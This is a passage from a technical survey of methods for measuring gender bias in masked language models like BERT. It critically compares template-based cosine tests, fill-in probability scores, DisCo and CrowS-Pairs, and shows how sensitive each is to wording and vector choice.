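Delobelle and colleagues tested the first explanation with eleven templates, nine supposedly neutral and two deliberately non-neutral. They drew 20 random sets of ten professions from a list of female-dominated jobs and 20 from a list of male-dominated jobs, then calculated bias scores for the sets with each template. Some sets should score higher than others, and if the neutral templates add no meaning, they should all rank the sets in much the same order.

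Neutral templates should agree almost perfectly, but with the CLS vector, correlations between them were often very weak and sometimes negative. The correlation between "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there" was slightly below zero, even though they contain exactly the same words. With so few sets, a slightly negative correlation is hard to distinguish from a weak positive one, but either is far from the expected agreement.

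In a second experiment, Delobelle and colleagues left the slot empty and compared BERT's probabilities for the words that could fill it across templates. If two templates are equally neutral, these probabilities should match. They measured the mismatch by *relative entropy*, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. For example, if BERT gives "he" and "she" 50% each in one template, a template with 60% and 40% has a relative entropy of 0.02 from it, and one with 90% and 10% has 0.37. The table shows each template's divergence from "This is the [word]", first over BERT's whole vocabulary and then over gender words only.

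| Template | All words | Gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Here is the [word] | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| That is the [word] | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| It is the [word] | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| There is the [word] | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| The [word] is here | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| The [word] is there | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| The [word] is a person | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| The [word] is a [MASK] | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| The [word] is an engineer (not neutral) | 4.70 | 1.49 |
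| The [word] is a nurse with superior technical skills (not neutral) | 5.02 | 0.72 |

Delobelle and colleagues conclude that the templates are not completely neutral but that the idea has some merit, since all the neutral ones diverge less than the two loaded ones. This is true in the first column but not in the second, which is more relevant to gender. There, the neutral template "The [word] is a [MASK]" diverges more than the loaded sentence about a nurse. The first column partly measures harmless differences in meaning, since almost anything can be "here" but only a person can be "a person".

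The other seven neutral templates differ little in the gender words they favour, with divergences from 0.05 to 0.22. Yet Delobelle and colleagues singled out "The [word] is a person", which has a divergence of 0.17, for its negative correlations with other templates. A template's leaning towards male or female words therefore seems too small to explain most of the disagreement, and the choice of vector is a more likely cause.

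### The sentence's vector or the word's own

The CLS vector has an obvious weakness as a summary of "This is Adam". In training, BERT used it to judge whether two passages of text followed each other, a task in which the gender of a name rarely matters. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates and most of the code but replaced the sentence's vector with the final vector of the inserted word. They also added a test that pairs male and female names with male- and female-dominated occupations. These are some of their results for gender with neutral templates:

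| Test | Smaller BERT, sentence | Smaller BERT, word | Larger BERT, sentence | Larger BERT, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names; career and family | −0.74 | 0.67 | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| science and arts; male and female words | 0.11 | 1.02 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| names; occupations | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| names; competence | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| names; likability | −0.66 | 0.64 | −0.29 | 0.13 |

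In the smaller model, every score rises when the word's own vector replaces the sentence's, and two change from clearly negative to clearly positive. In the larger model, only the occupation test gives a sizeable score with either vector.

Across gender, race and other tests on six contextual models, Tan and Celis counted 93 cases in which the word's own vector, the sentence's vector or both gave a significant result. Only the word's vector did in 34 cases, only the sentence's vector did in 24, and both did in 35. They recommend using both vectors, since testing only one can miss a bias that the other would reveal. But only one vector gave a significant result in 58 of the 93 cases, and a researcher who tries both has two chances of finding one.

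Tan and Celis also report that every significant result agreed with the stereotype. However, a result that contradicts the stereotype can never be significant in their test, because the p-value is the share of random divisions of the words that score higher than the real one. A strong result against the stereotype has a very negative score, so its p-value is near 1.

Repeating the tests gives better evidence about which vector to use. Husse and Spitz reran both versions on the smaller BERT. With the word's own vector, their scores were close to Tan and Celis's for careers (0.47 versus 0.67) and occupations (1.03 versus 0.98). With the sentence's vector, they got 1.05 for careers, while Tan and Celis got −0.74 and the full results supplied by May and colleagues gave −0.34. Husse and Spitz call their differences from the original BERT results slight and suggest they come from cleaned-up templates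 and a different copy of the model. But a change from −0.34 to 1.05 is not slight, and if tidying the templates can cause it, the sentence's vector is too sensitive for these tests.

Delobelle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by repeating their template comparison with the word's own vector. The templates then agreed better with one another, though not perfectly, because BERT's layers mix the rest of the sentence into that vector as well. The researchers also compared six ways of obtaining a vector, some with a template and some without. The two methods based on CLS correlated weakly with the others and with each other.

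The choice of vector for rare words seems to matter less. BERT cuts these words into pieces, each with its own vector, and some researchers use the first piece, others the last piece or the average. In Husse and Spitz's template tests, the score for names and occupations was 0.97 with the first piece, 1.11 with the last and 1.03 with the average.

### A few numbers that dominate the cosine

Even with the right vector, the cosine may mostly measure something other than meaning. A cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the two vectors, and a position with very large numbers can outweigh all the rest. Take three imaginary vectors, in which the first number depends on where the word is in the sentence and the other two carry its meaning:

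- doctor: (20, 1, 0)
- he: (20, 1, 0)
- she: (20, 0, 1)

Using only the last two numbers, "doctor" has a cosine of 1 with "he" and 0 with "she". Including the first number changes the cosines to 1.000 and 0.998, so the difference in meaning almost disappears. If "he" then appears in a different place and its first number drops to 5, its cosine with "doctor" falls to 0.989. "Doctor" is now closer to "she", although no meaning has changed.

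BERT's vectors have this problem. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated the cosines between 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. They then removed the one position, out of 768 in BERT, that contributed most to the average cosine, and recalculated the cosines. If every position mattered about equally, the new cosines would predict the old ones almost perfectly. The table shows how much of the variation in the old cosines the new ones explained.

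| Vectors | Variation explained after removing one position |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 98.7% |
| BERT, starting vectors | 99.9% |
| BERT, second-to-last layer | 4.6% |
| BERT, last layer | 21.3% |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 56.6% |

In BERT's last layer, which most of the association tests use, the value at a single position therefore accounts for most of the differences between cosines. In RoBERTa's last layer, removing three positions lowers the explained share to 30.1%. The dominant position affects association tests because its value varies from token to token. If the value were large but constant, it would add the same amount to every cosine and largely cancel out.

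Timkey and van Schijndel call such positions "rogue dimensions". They set individual positions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The positions that dominate the cosine were not the ones that mattered most for predictions, though this mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer than in the other models. The dominant positions correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's place in the text. This might explain why "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there" give unrelated scores, since they differ mainly in where the word is. But Timkey and van Schijndel didn't test gender associations, so their results don't show how much of the instability comes from this source.

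Their remedy is to subtract each position's average value over a large sample of tokens and divide by its standard deviation, which puts all positions on the same scale. Cosines calculated afterwards agreed better with people's judgements of how similar words are. None of the association tests on BERT described here made this adjustment.

### Averaging over natural sentences

If every sentence gives a different score, one response is to measure the whole range of scores. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) does this using sentences from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014 instead of templates. For each word in a WEAT test, a program picks a random comment containing the word and takes the word's own vector from BERT's last layer. It then calculates an ordinary WEAT effect size from these vectors. It does this 10,000 times, picking new comments each time.

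The result is a spread of 10,000 effect sizes, which Guo and Caliskan combine with a *random-effects model*. Medical researchers use this method to pool trials when they expect the true effect to differ from one trial to the next. The pooled score is a weighted average:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect size) / sum of weights

weight = 1 / (variance within the sample + variance between samples)

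If we treat a template's score as one draw from a wide distribution, two studies that use different templates can disagree even if neither contains an error. Effect sizes from noisier samples get less weight.

Guo and Caliskan ran each test twice, once with comments drawn at random and once with a fixed set of sentences that was the same for every model. For BERT, the pooled effects on gender were:

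| Test | Random comments | Fixed comments |
|---|---|---|
| names; career and family | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| maths and arts; male and female words | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| science and arts; male and female words | −0.07 | 0.17 |

Guo and Caliskan say the two procedures give similar scores, but for BERT the career score more than halves and the science score changes sign. With random comments, BERT again links maths but not science with men, while with fixed comments the maths and science scores are nearly equal. Averaging over thousands of sentences has reduced the dependence on context but not removed it.

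All six results have a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, including the −0.07. The p-values are this small mainly because the researchers chose to run 10,000 repetitions. When they ran 1,000 instead, the scores changed by less than 0.1, but five results from various tests and models stopped being significant. A small p-value here means only that the average over these comments is not exactly zero for these particular words, which is a much weaker claim than that BERT has a stereotype about science.

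Using natural sentences from Reddit also causes problems. Reddit's users are mostly young, male and American. A comment about a nurse may mention the nurse's gender, so the score can reflect the comment's content as well as the model's general associations. The method still relies on cosines from BERT's last layer, where one position dominates.

Husse and Spitz compared templates with Reddit comments. For names and occupations on the smaller BERT, the score fell from 1.03 with templates to 0.77 with comments when they used the word's own vector, from 0.69 to 0.40 with Guo and Caliskan's pooling method, and from 0.48 to 0.29 with the sentence's vector. All six scores link male names with male-dominated jobs, so the direction of this association seems fairly reliable, though its size varies more than threefold. The link between gender and careers is less stable. It was between 0.30 and 1.05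 with names, but about 0.2 when Husse and Spitz replaced the names with words such as "he" and "woman".

Researchers still use the WEAT word lists on language models. *RPAM* (2026), which proposes a new measure of association, uses all ten of the original tests. Researchers agree less about whether to keep comparing vectors. Delobelle and colleagues recommend measures based on the model's probabilities for filling a blank, together with Tan and Celis's version of the vector test. Husse and Spitz found cosine tests more reliable than the one probability-based test they tried, whose scores changed considerably with the choice of words.

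## How does asking a model to fill a blank measure a stereotype?

A fill-in test measures a stereotype by checking whether naming a profession makes "he" or "she" more likely to fill the blank. It uses the probabilities BERT learned to produce in training, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a vector or a way of comparing vectors. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* because tests based on cosine similarity had given inconsistent results on models like BERT.

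### The log probability bias score

To test the word "programmer", a researcher follows these steps:

1. Write a template that links a gender word with the test word, such as "He is a programmer".
2. Hide the gender word and read off the probability of "he" in "[MASK] is a programmer".
3. Hide the test word as well and read off the probability of "he" for the opening gap in "[MASK] is a [MASK]". This is the prior.
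4. Divide the probability from step 2 by the prior and take the logarithm.

The result shows how far the word "programmer" raises or lowers the probability of "he". The researcher does the same for "she" and subtracts:

score = log (p(he) with "programmer" / prior of he) − log (p(she) with "programmer" / prior of she)

This difference is the log probability bias score. Here is a calculation with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

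| | he | she |
|---|---|---|
| "[MASK] is a [MASK]" (prior) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "[MASK] is a programmer" | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| probability divided by prior | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| logarithm | 0.41 | −0.69 |

The score is 0.41 − (−0.69), or 1.10. "He" is 4 times as likely as "she" without the profession and 12 times as likely with it. "Programmer" therefore triples the odds of "he" over "she", and 1.10 is the natural logarithm of 3. A score of 0 would mean that the profession left the odds unchanged.

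A profession can have a negative score even if the model prefers "he". Suppose that for "librarian" the model gives "he" a probability of 0.45 and "she" 0.25. "He" is 1.8 times as likely as "she", but the prior ratio is 4, so the score is −0.80 and the profession counts as leaning female. Researchers disagree about whether to subtract the prior, and *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) defines the score both ways.

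By Bayes' theorem, the score also measures how much more likely a profession is after one gender word than after the other. If "programmer" triples the odds of "he" over "she", then "programmer" is three times as likely after "he" as after "she". A researcher could in principle get the same number by fixing the gender word and masking the profession, as in "The woman worked as a [MASK]". In practice the two numbers can differ, because BERT estimates the probabilities for each blank separately and those estimates may be inconsistent.

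The prior cancels out when a researcher compares two professions in the same template. "Programmer" and "librarian" have the same prior, so their scores would differ by 1.90 whatever the prior was. The prior affects only whether a single profession, or a whole group, leans male or female.

The calculation is still in use. *FairLangProc* (2025), a package for measuring fairness, includes it and extends it to more than two groups by taking the variance of the log ratios. The variance shows how unequally a profession affects the groups but not which group it favours. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) uses the softmax function to convert a similar log ratio into a gender distribution for each profession. In the example above, this would make programmers 75% male and 25% female. These percentages are easy to mistake for the imaginary model's predictions,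 but in the actual sentence the model gives "he" 92% of the combined probability of "he" and "she".

### How far the template resembles an analogy

In *RobBERT* (2020), Delobelle, Winters and Berendt contrast neutral templates such as "[MASK] is a word" with "[MASK] is a zookeeper", which they say might "resemble an analogy in textual form". Like an analogy test, this template relates a gender word to a profession and leaves a gap for the model to fill.

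In an analogy such as "man is to doctor as woman is to …", the program has to infer the relation from a complete pair of words, whereas the template states the relation with the words "is a". The template test also doesn't involve subtracting one word's vector from another's or searching for the word nearest to the result.

Some objections to analogy tests don't apply to template tests, because the researcher compares only two fixed candidates, "he" and "she". The test needs no rule to exclude the words in the question from the possible answers, and no answer can score highest just because it is similar to the starting word.

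The association test from the previous sections is more similar to the template test, since both subtract a female score from a male one. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) describes the log ratio as the counterpart of the cosine in the association test and calculates an effect size from it in the same way.

### The comparison with cosine tests

Kurita and colleagues ran five of the original association tests on BERT with both methods. For the gender tests, they used templates such as "[gender word] likes [test word]" and "[gender word] is interested in [test word]". For the cosine version, they took vectors from BERT's last layer and hid the gender word while computing the test word's vector, and vice versa. They also ran the cosine test on GloVe vectors, using only words in BERT's vocabulary. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.01:

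| Test | GloVe, cosine | BERT, cosine | BERT, fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European American and African American names; pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| male and female; career and family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| male and female; maths and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| male and female; science and arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

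None of the cosine tests on BERT was significant, but all five fill-in tests were. Kurita and colleagues conclude that their fill-in method is more sensitive.

The two methods differ much less in effect size than in significance. In the science and arts test, the effect sizes are 0.88 and 0.96, and in the test with European American and African American names, the cosine effect is larger than the fill-in effect. The cosine version of the names test had little chance of reaching significance because it shuffles the names, and BERT's vocabulary contains only five of the African American ones. The fill-in version shuffles the pleasant and unpleasant words, and there are more of them.

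The methods also used different words. Many of the original names and nouns made the templates ungrammatical, so Kurita and colleagues replaced them with "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women" for the fill-in test. As a result, the career test used names to measure cosines but pronouns and common nouns to measure probabilities. This could explain part of the difference in results, especially since Husse and Spitz later found that changing the words changes fill-in scores considerably.

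The p-values for the fill-in tests are also surprisingly low. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested maths and arts words on GloVe, with eight words on each side, and found an effect size of 1.06 with a p-value of 0.018. A smaller effect with the same number of words should normally give a higher p-value, but Kurita and colleagues report one below 0.01 for an effect size of 0.85. Counting each word several times, for example once per template, would explain this, but they describe averaging the scores for each word.

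The table is good evidence that BERT's probabilities follow familiar stereotypes about careers and school subjects. It is weaker evidence that fill-in tests detect stereotypes that cosine tests miss, because all three cosine scores for gender are in the same direction.

### Job titles, skills and traits

Kurita and colleagues then calculated the score for individual words in larger lists, which included job titles and skills, using "he" and "she" as the gender words. The job titles came from the 1,000 best-paid entries in a list of public employees in Montgomery County, Maryland. The skills were technology skills from O*NET, a US database of occupations.

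| List | Share leaning male |
|---|---|
| titles of well-paid jobs | 88.5% |
| technology skills | 84.0% |
| positive traits | 80.0% |
| negative traits | 78.9% |

They interpret these figures as a strong preference for male pronouns and warn against using BERT to filter résumés. But the figures don't show that BERT associates men with prestige, because there is no matching figure for badly paid jobs. If BERT also preferred male pronouns for 88% of those titles, its preference would be unrelated to pay.

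Positive and negative adjectives lean male at almost the same rate, so the male lean has little to do with whether the trait is flattering. More likely, almost any adjective raises the probability of "he" relative to "she" when it replaces the second gap in "[MASK] is [MASK]". Subtracting the prior was supposed to remove a general male preference, but it removes only the preference BERT shows when both gaps are empty. If that preference is stronger once the second gap is filled, the difference remains in every word's score.

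The percentages also depend only on the direction of each score, so a word with a score of 0.01 counts as much as one with a score of 2.

### Sixty professions grouped by who does them

Comparing groups of professions avoids most of this problem, because anything that raises every score equally cancels out. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) chose 60 professions from 2019 US labour statistics. Women made up between 88.3% and 98.7% of workers in 20 of them, between 0.7% and 3.3% in another 20, and close to half in the remaining 20.

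They combined each profession with 18 gender words, half male and half female, such as "my mother" and "my son". Each combination went into five templates:

- "[gender word] is a [profession]"
- "[gender word] works as a [profession]"
- "[gender word] applied for the position of [profession]"
- "[gender word], the [profession], had a good day at work"
- "[gender word] wants to become a [profession]"

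This gave 5,400 sentences. For each one, Bartl and colleagues calculated the logarithm of the gender word's probability divided by its prior, using the smaller version of BERT. These are the averages, with the male score minus the female score in the last column:

| Professions | Female words | Male words | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | −1.18 |
| mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
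| about half women | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Professions done mostly by women raised the odds of a female word by a factor of about 3.3, and those done mostly by men raised the odds of a male word by a factor of about 2.7. A general preference for male words cannot explain this result, because it would push both groups in the same direction. In the female group, the strongest associations were for professions with a well-known stereotype, such as nurse, secretary, receptionist and housekeeper. Paralegals and dental hygienists are also mostly women, but their professions had little effect on the odds of either male or female words.

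The balanced professions raise the odds of a male word about 1.5 times. Bartl and colleagues take this as a sign that people see the typical worker as male unless women usually do the job. That may be right, but this result depends on the prior, unlike the contrast between the other two groups. If "My [MASK] is a [MASK]" favours female words, perhaps because people write about their mothers in such sentences, every profession will look more male than it should.

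Bartl and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. They used 4,454 passages from Wikipedia in which they had swapped the genders of people, including first names. The averages afterwards were:

| Professions | Female words | Male words | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly women | 0.36 | −0.14 | −0.50 |
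| mostly men | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| about half women | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.13 |

The gap between the mostly male and mostly female professions fell from 2.17 to 0.58. Most of the change came from female words, whose score for mostly male professions rose by 0.96, while that of male words rose by only 0.05. Male and female scores can both be positive because naming a profession also makes other words less likely. For example, "My dog" is a plausible start to a sentence with two blanks but not to one that ends in "is a plumber".

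Bartl and colleagues suggest that the change may have been larger for female words because the swapped text contained slightly more female names and nouns than male ones. The experiment doesn't show how much the swapping itself contributed. The passages came from a collection that already had equal numbers of male and female examples, so further training on the original text might also have reduced the gap. A German version of the test did not isolate stereotypes, because German profession nouns are marked for gender.

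### Ratios without a prior

Hossain and colleagues use a simpler measure that leaves out the prior. They put 60 occupations into 51 templates, such as "[MASK] dreams of being a good [occupation]", and calculate the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". They average this over the templates for each occupation, take the absolute value, and average again over the occupations.

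The smaller BERT scored 1.27, which corresponds to one pronoun being about 2.4 times as likely as the other. Because the calculation ignores the sign, a stereotype and a general male preference can produce the same score. The imaginary Model A from earlier, which gives "he" 80% for both engineers and nurses, would score 2. Model B, which gives "he" 70% for engineers and 30% for nurses, would score just 1.22, even though it is the only one of the two that treats the professions differently.

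The score also depends heavily on the gender words. With "he" and "she", the larger ALBERT model scored 0.25 and the larger BERT scored 1.98, so ALBERT appeared far less biased. With "his" and "her", which needed different templates such as "[MASK] dream is to become a full-time [occupation]", the two models were fairly close, at 2.26 for ALBERT and 2.55 for BERT.

Hossain and colleagues also trained the models further on news sentences, adding a copy of each sentence with the gender swapped. BERT's score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. Every training sentence contained a pronoun and one of the same 60 occupations that appear in the test, so this result is weak evidence about other occupations.

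### Comparing pronoun ranks

Researchers can also sort the whole vocabulary by probability and compare the positions of "he" and "she". Delobelle and colleagues did this for professions with RobBERT, their Dutch model. The male pronoun ranked higher for every profession except "actrice" (actress). *FairDistillation* (2022) uses the same measure and explains that a positive difference in rank means "she" ranks above "he".

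Ranks make different templates easier to compare, but they discard the size of the preference. "He" and "she" would rank first and second whether their probabilities were 62% and 32% or 95% and 3%. Ranks also exaggerate small differences among unlikely words, because thousands of words have nearly the same tiny probability and a negligible change can shift a pronoun by hundreds of places.

### Comparing the model's top completions

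In all the tests so far, the researcher has to decide in advance which stereotypes to look for. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced DisCo, short for "discovery of correlations", a test designed to also find unexpected ones.

The DisCo test uses templates such as "[person] studied [MASK] at college" and "[person] likes to [MASK]". Researchers replace [person] with many male and female names, or with nouns such as "the poetess", and record the model's three most likely words for [MASK] each time. For each word the model supplies, a chi-squared test checks whether it appears at different rates for men and women, with a correction for the large number of tests. The DisCo score is the average number of words per template that show a significant difference.

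| Model | Score with names | Score with nouns |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| BERT, larger | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT, smaller | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| ALBERT, larger | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The gendered subjects included art and music, and the gendered activities included playing, cooking and reading. To check that the scores weren't due to chance, Webster and colleagues assigned the names and nouns to random groups instead of genders. With random groups, the score never exceeded 0.1.

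A DisCo score shows that the completions differ by gender, but not by how much. A word that moves from third place for men to fourth for women counts as much as one that disappears. The score also tends to rise with the number of names, since small differences are more likely to be significant with a longer list. According to Delobelle and colleagues' survey, Lauscher and colleagues later replaced the top three words with all words above a probability of 0.1, which avoids counting unlikely completions.

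The choice between names and nouns can determine whether a model appears biased. The larger ALBERT scores 0.0 with nouns and 3.1 with names. When Webster and colleagues trained the larger BERT on a version of Wikipedia with added gender-swapped sentences, its score fell from 1.0 to 0.1 with nouns but only from 3.4 to 3.1 with names. The swapped words came from the same list as the nouns in the test, and the list contained no names.

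A further experiment showed that some of the improvement can spread to other words. Webster and colleagues replaced names beginning with A to M in the training text with names of randomly chosen gender. The score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. For names beginning with N to Z, which they had not replaced, it fell from 2.5 to 2.0, and for nouns it fell from 1.1 to 0.8. A low score after such training is therefore most convincing when the test uses words that the training did not target.

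### Scoring whole sentences

Templates cover only stereotypes that fit a short pattern. For more variety, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One sentence reads "It was a very important discovery, one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its partner replaces "female" with "male". The resulting dataset, *CrowS-Pairs*, has 1,508 pairs, 262 of them about gender.

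To score a sentence, a program hides one word at a time and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the original words. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, had developed this method because a masked language model has no direct way to calculate the probability of a whole sentence. Nangia and colleagues changed it in one respect, which is that the program never hides the words that differ between the two sentences:

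score = sum of log p(word, given all the other words), over the words that both sentences share

In the example, the program hides "discovery", "expect" and "astrophysicist" in turn, but "female" or "male" stays visible. If the program also scored the word "male", a sentence could score higher just because "male" is common in the training text. Leaving the gender word out of the score has much the same purpose as subtracting the prior. If BERT's probabilities were consistent with each other, then by Bayes' theorem, comparing how likely "programmer" is after "he" and after "she" would give exactly the log probability bias score.

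A model's result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, so 50% would mean no overall preference. On the 262 gender pairs, BERT scored 58.0%, RoBERTa 57.3% and ALBERT 64.9%. With that many pairs, a model with no preference would usually score within about 6 points of 50%. All three models are outside that range, but BERT and RoBERTa differ by only two pairs.

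Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, object that the model often fails to predict the hidden words. BERT's top prediction was the original word in 63% of cases. They argue that this makes its probabilities an unreliable basis for a bias score, and that applications usually give the model complete sentences. They instead give the model the whole sentence and ask it to reproduce every word, which BERT does with 83% accuracy and RoBERTa with over 99%.

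The higher accuracy isn't surprising, because the answers are in the input. A bias test also doesn't need the model to predict the exact word. If "astrophysicist" has a probability of 2% after "male" and 1% after "female", neither prediction would be correct, but the difference would still be informative. The argument about how applications use the model is more convincing, and it applies to every test that hides words.

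Blodgett and colleagues found faults in the CrowS-Pairs data, according to Delobelle and colleagues' survey. The percentage also doesn't reflect how strongly the model prefers one sentence over the other. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) counts the closely matched pairs as a major strength, but notes that short, isolated sentences cannot capture stereotypes that depend on a longer context.

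### Words that take several tokens

A [MASK] marker can hide only one token, so words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens complicate fill-in tests. How they do so depends on which word the researcher hides.

When the profession is visible, a researcher can read off the probability of a single-token gender word such as "he" in the usual way, even if the profession takes several tokens. The prior is harder to handle because the profession is hidden. For "My son is a medical records technician", Bartl and colleagues hide every token of the profession, which gives "My [MASK] is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]". Three markers suggest a longer phrase than one does, so the prior can differ from the prior for "nurse", and then it no longer cancels out exactly when a researcher compares the two professions.

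If the gender word is split into several tokens, no single probability represents it. This mostly affects names. Hossain and colleagues could not run their test of male and female names on RoBERTa or ALBERT because those models' vocabularies lack many common names. The simplest solution is to drop the missing words, but this restricts the test to words common in the training text and can leave very few, as with the five African American names.

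Hiding a profession is harder still when the word takes several tokens. RoBERTa and ALBERT split even "engineer" into multiple tokens, so Hossain and colleagues could not have these models predict it for a single blank.

The sentence-scoring method can handle words that BERT splits into several tokens, because it hides one token at a time, but the scores can be badly wrong. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the program hides "so" and leaves "uven" and "ir" visible, hardly any other token fits, so the model gives "so" a very high probability. The same happens with the other pieces, and a rare word ends up with a higher score than many common ones.

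Suppose a word has two pieces, and the model gives each piece a probability of 0.9 when the other is visible. Multiplying them gives 0.81, which makes the word look very likely. If the program hides both pieces, the first might have a probability of only 0.001. Once the first piece is restored, the second has a probability of 0.9, so the whole word has a probability of 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009.

Kauf and Ivanova recommend the latter calculation, in which the program hides the current piece and all later pieces of the same word. They tested it on a set of simple English sentences, in which BERT split 19.6% of the words and RoBERTa split 40.3%. It brought the scores for rare words back into line with their frequency. On a large set of grammar tests, it raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

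The problem probably makes some stereotypes harder to detect, though Kauf and Ivanova did not test this. If the visible pieces of a profession's name reveal the hidden one, the model barely needs the rest of the sentence, and changing "he" to "she" will hardly affect the score. The inflation cancels out because both versions of the sentence contain the same inflated word, but so does most of the evidence of a stereotype about that profession.

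## How much does the wording of a template change the score?

Changing one or two words in a template can change the result of a fill-in test as much as switching models does. Templates that were supposed to be equivalent also gave different results in the cosine tests, but much of that difference probably came from the choice of vector, which doesn't affect fill-in tests.

### One template and four rewordings

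Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, started with the template "[gender word] is [trait]". They wrote four alternatives and calculated the log probability bias score for lists of positive and negative traits, using the smaller version of RoBERTa. These are the shares of traits that leaned male:

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
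|---|---|---|
| [gender word] is [trait] | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [gender word] was [trait] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [gender word] can be described as [trait] | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| average of the four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The other two rewordings were "tends to be" and "is prone to being". For the average to reach 52.5%, they must average about 69% for positive traits.

The original template came from *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, which found that about 80% of both positive and negative traits leaned male on BERT. On this template alone, BERT leans strongly male and RoBERTa strongly female. But the two models' scores differ by 58 points on positive traits, and changing the wording can shift RoBERTa's score by 60. A fair comparison would need results from both models on all five templates.

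### Why a conclusion can reverse

These percentages count only the sign of each score, so a small shift that affects every trait can change the result completely. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Trait | "is" | "was" |
|---|---|---|
| calm | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| kind | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| honest | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| clever | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| bold | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Every score rises by 0.25, which multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 1.3. The share of traits leaning male goes from 20% to 80%, but the traits keep the same order and the same differences in score.

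Each template has its own prior, and any error in that prior shifts every score from the template in the same direction.

Seshadri and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. The shares for positive and negative traits are within 4.4 points of each other in every row of their table, although both range from below 10% to above 65% across the table. The rewordings seem mainly to have made adjectives in general look more or less male. The shares don't show whether individual traits kept their order, so the experiment is weaker evidence against comparisons between traits.

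Rewording can also change the scores for whole sentences. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models*, took 100 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs and reworded the stereotyped phrase in three to five ways. For example, "bad at saving money" became "bad at pinching pennies". On the gender pairs, scores for the original and the paraphrases favoured the same side in 71% of cases for DistilBERT and 67% for BERT, but only 43% for the larger RoBERTa and 38% for ALBERT. Most of the differences in log-likelihood within a pair were between −0.25 and 0.25, so a slight change could reverse them. They suggest treating two sentences whose difference falls in that range as about equally likely.

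Wording also matters when researchers train a masked model for a practical task. Seshadri and colleagues trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "An accountant bought a car" neither implies nor rules out "A woman bought a car", so the right answer is "neutral". With active sentences like these, the model answered "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. When the sentences were passive ("A car was bought by an accountant"), it answered "neutral" 17.5 points more often for female words.

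Their results for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, are less dramatic. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the conclusion about gender bias. Nine of these turned a significant result into a non-significant one, three did the opposite, and only one reversed the direction of the bias. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 would count as a changed conclusion even though the evidence is almost the same.

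The choice of template can also affect whether an attempt to reduce bias appears to work. Faber (2026), in *Mitigating gender bias in a Dutch language model by further pre-training*, further trained the Dutch model BERTje on about 1.26 million words from a feminist magazine and tested it on 500 occupations. With the Dutch for "[MASK] is a [occupation]", "he" was more likely than "she" for 491 occupations before the training and 317 after. With the Dutch for "The [MASK] is a [occupation]", "man" was more likely than "woman" for 493 occupations before and after.

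The two templates' results differ less in the strength of the preference. With the pronouns, the likelier gender was on average 110 times as probable as the other before the training and 2.7 times as probable after it. With the nouns, the averages were 43 times before and 6.4 times after. The use of different gender words may also explain part of the difference between the templates' results.

### What a rewording should preserve

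Seshadri and colleagues wanted their rewordings to convey something similar for the purpose of the task, but didn't require exact paraphrases. They asked a small group of language-processing experts to vote on the rewordings. Some differ from the original in ways that could matter. "He was honest" suits a biography of a dead person better than "He is honest", and "is prone to being" usually introduces a fault, so "She is prone to being generous" sounds odd.

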